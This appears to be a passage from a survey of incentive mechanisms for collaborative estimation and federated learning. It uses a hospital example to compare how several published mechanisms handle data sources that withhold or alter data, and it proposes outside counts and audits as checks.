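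One remedy is to compare rural hospitals only with one another. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses what is lost by comparing only similar data when sources estimate several averages and each can collect some kinds of data more cheaply than others. The sources may invent, alter or withhold data. If a source's data disagree with other data of the same kind, the server adds more noise to what it returns to that source.

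This works only if several sources collect each kind of data, so the server must sometimes ask sources for data that is expensive for them to collect. In favourable cases, the total burden is at most eight times the lowest achievable while leaving no source worse off than if it worked alone. In the worst case, the ratio grows with the square root of the number of sources, and provably no mechanism can avoid this. When there aren't enough other sources for the comparison, the mechanism relies on whichever source can collect the data most cheaply. That source gets back only the average of its own data, so it neither gains nor loses by withholding some of it.

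Comparing each source with the target population, as Capitaine and colleagues do, stops the city hospitals from setting the standard, but it can still undervalue the rural hospital. If a quarter of the target population is rural, 15% of the target patients have the condition. Each city hospital then differs from the target by 5 percentage points, and the rural hospital by 15. The server might request no data from the rural hospital, even though pooling equal amounts from all four hospitals would match the target exactly.

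The linear program of Procaccia and colleagues treats unusual data as valuable. In the example with two kinds of patient, one record from the hospital with different patients saved the other hospital from collecting 148 more records. But the program relies on each hospital to describe its own patients accurately.

Without a suitable reward, a source with unusual data may not take part. Yi, Niu and Wei (2025), in *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning*, find that sources with data of similar quality tend to join as a group. *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (2025) scores contributions by how much the sources' distributions differ. But a source can change this difference by withholding data, and the measure doesn't show whether it has. A city hospital could leave out enough patients without the condition to look like the rural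 one, as the drug company in Gao's example dropped failures to make a poor drug look good.

As with the drug trials, an outside count of patients, such as the hospital's admissions register, would help tell the two apart. If a hospital could legitimately submit only some of its records, an auditor could check a random sample of the missing ones to see whether they differ from those submitted.
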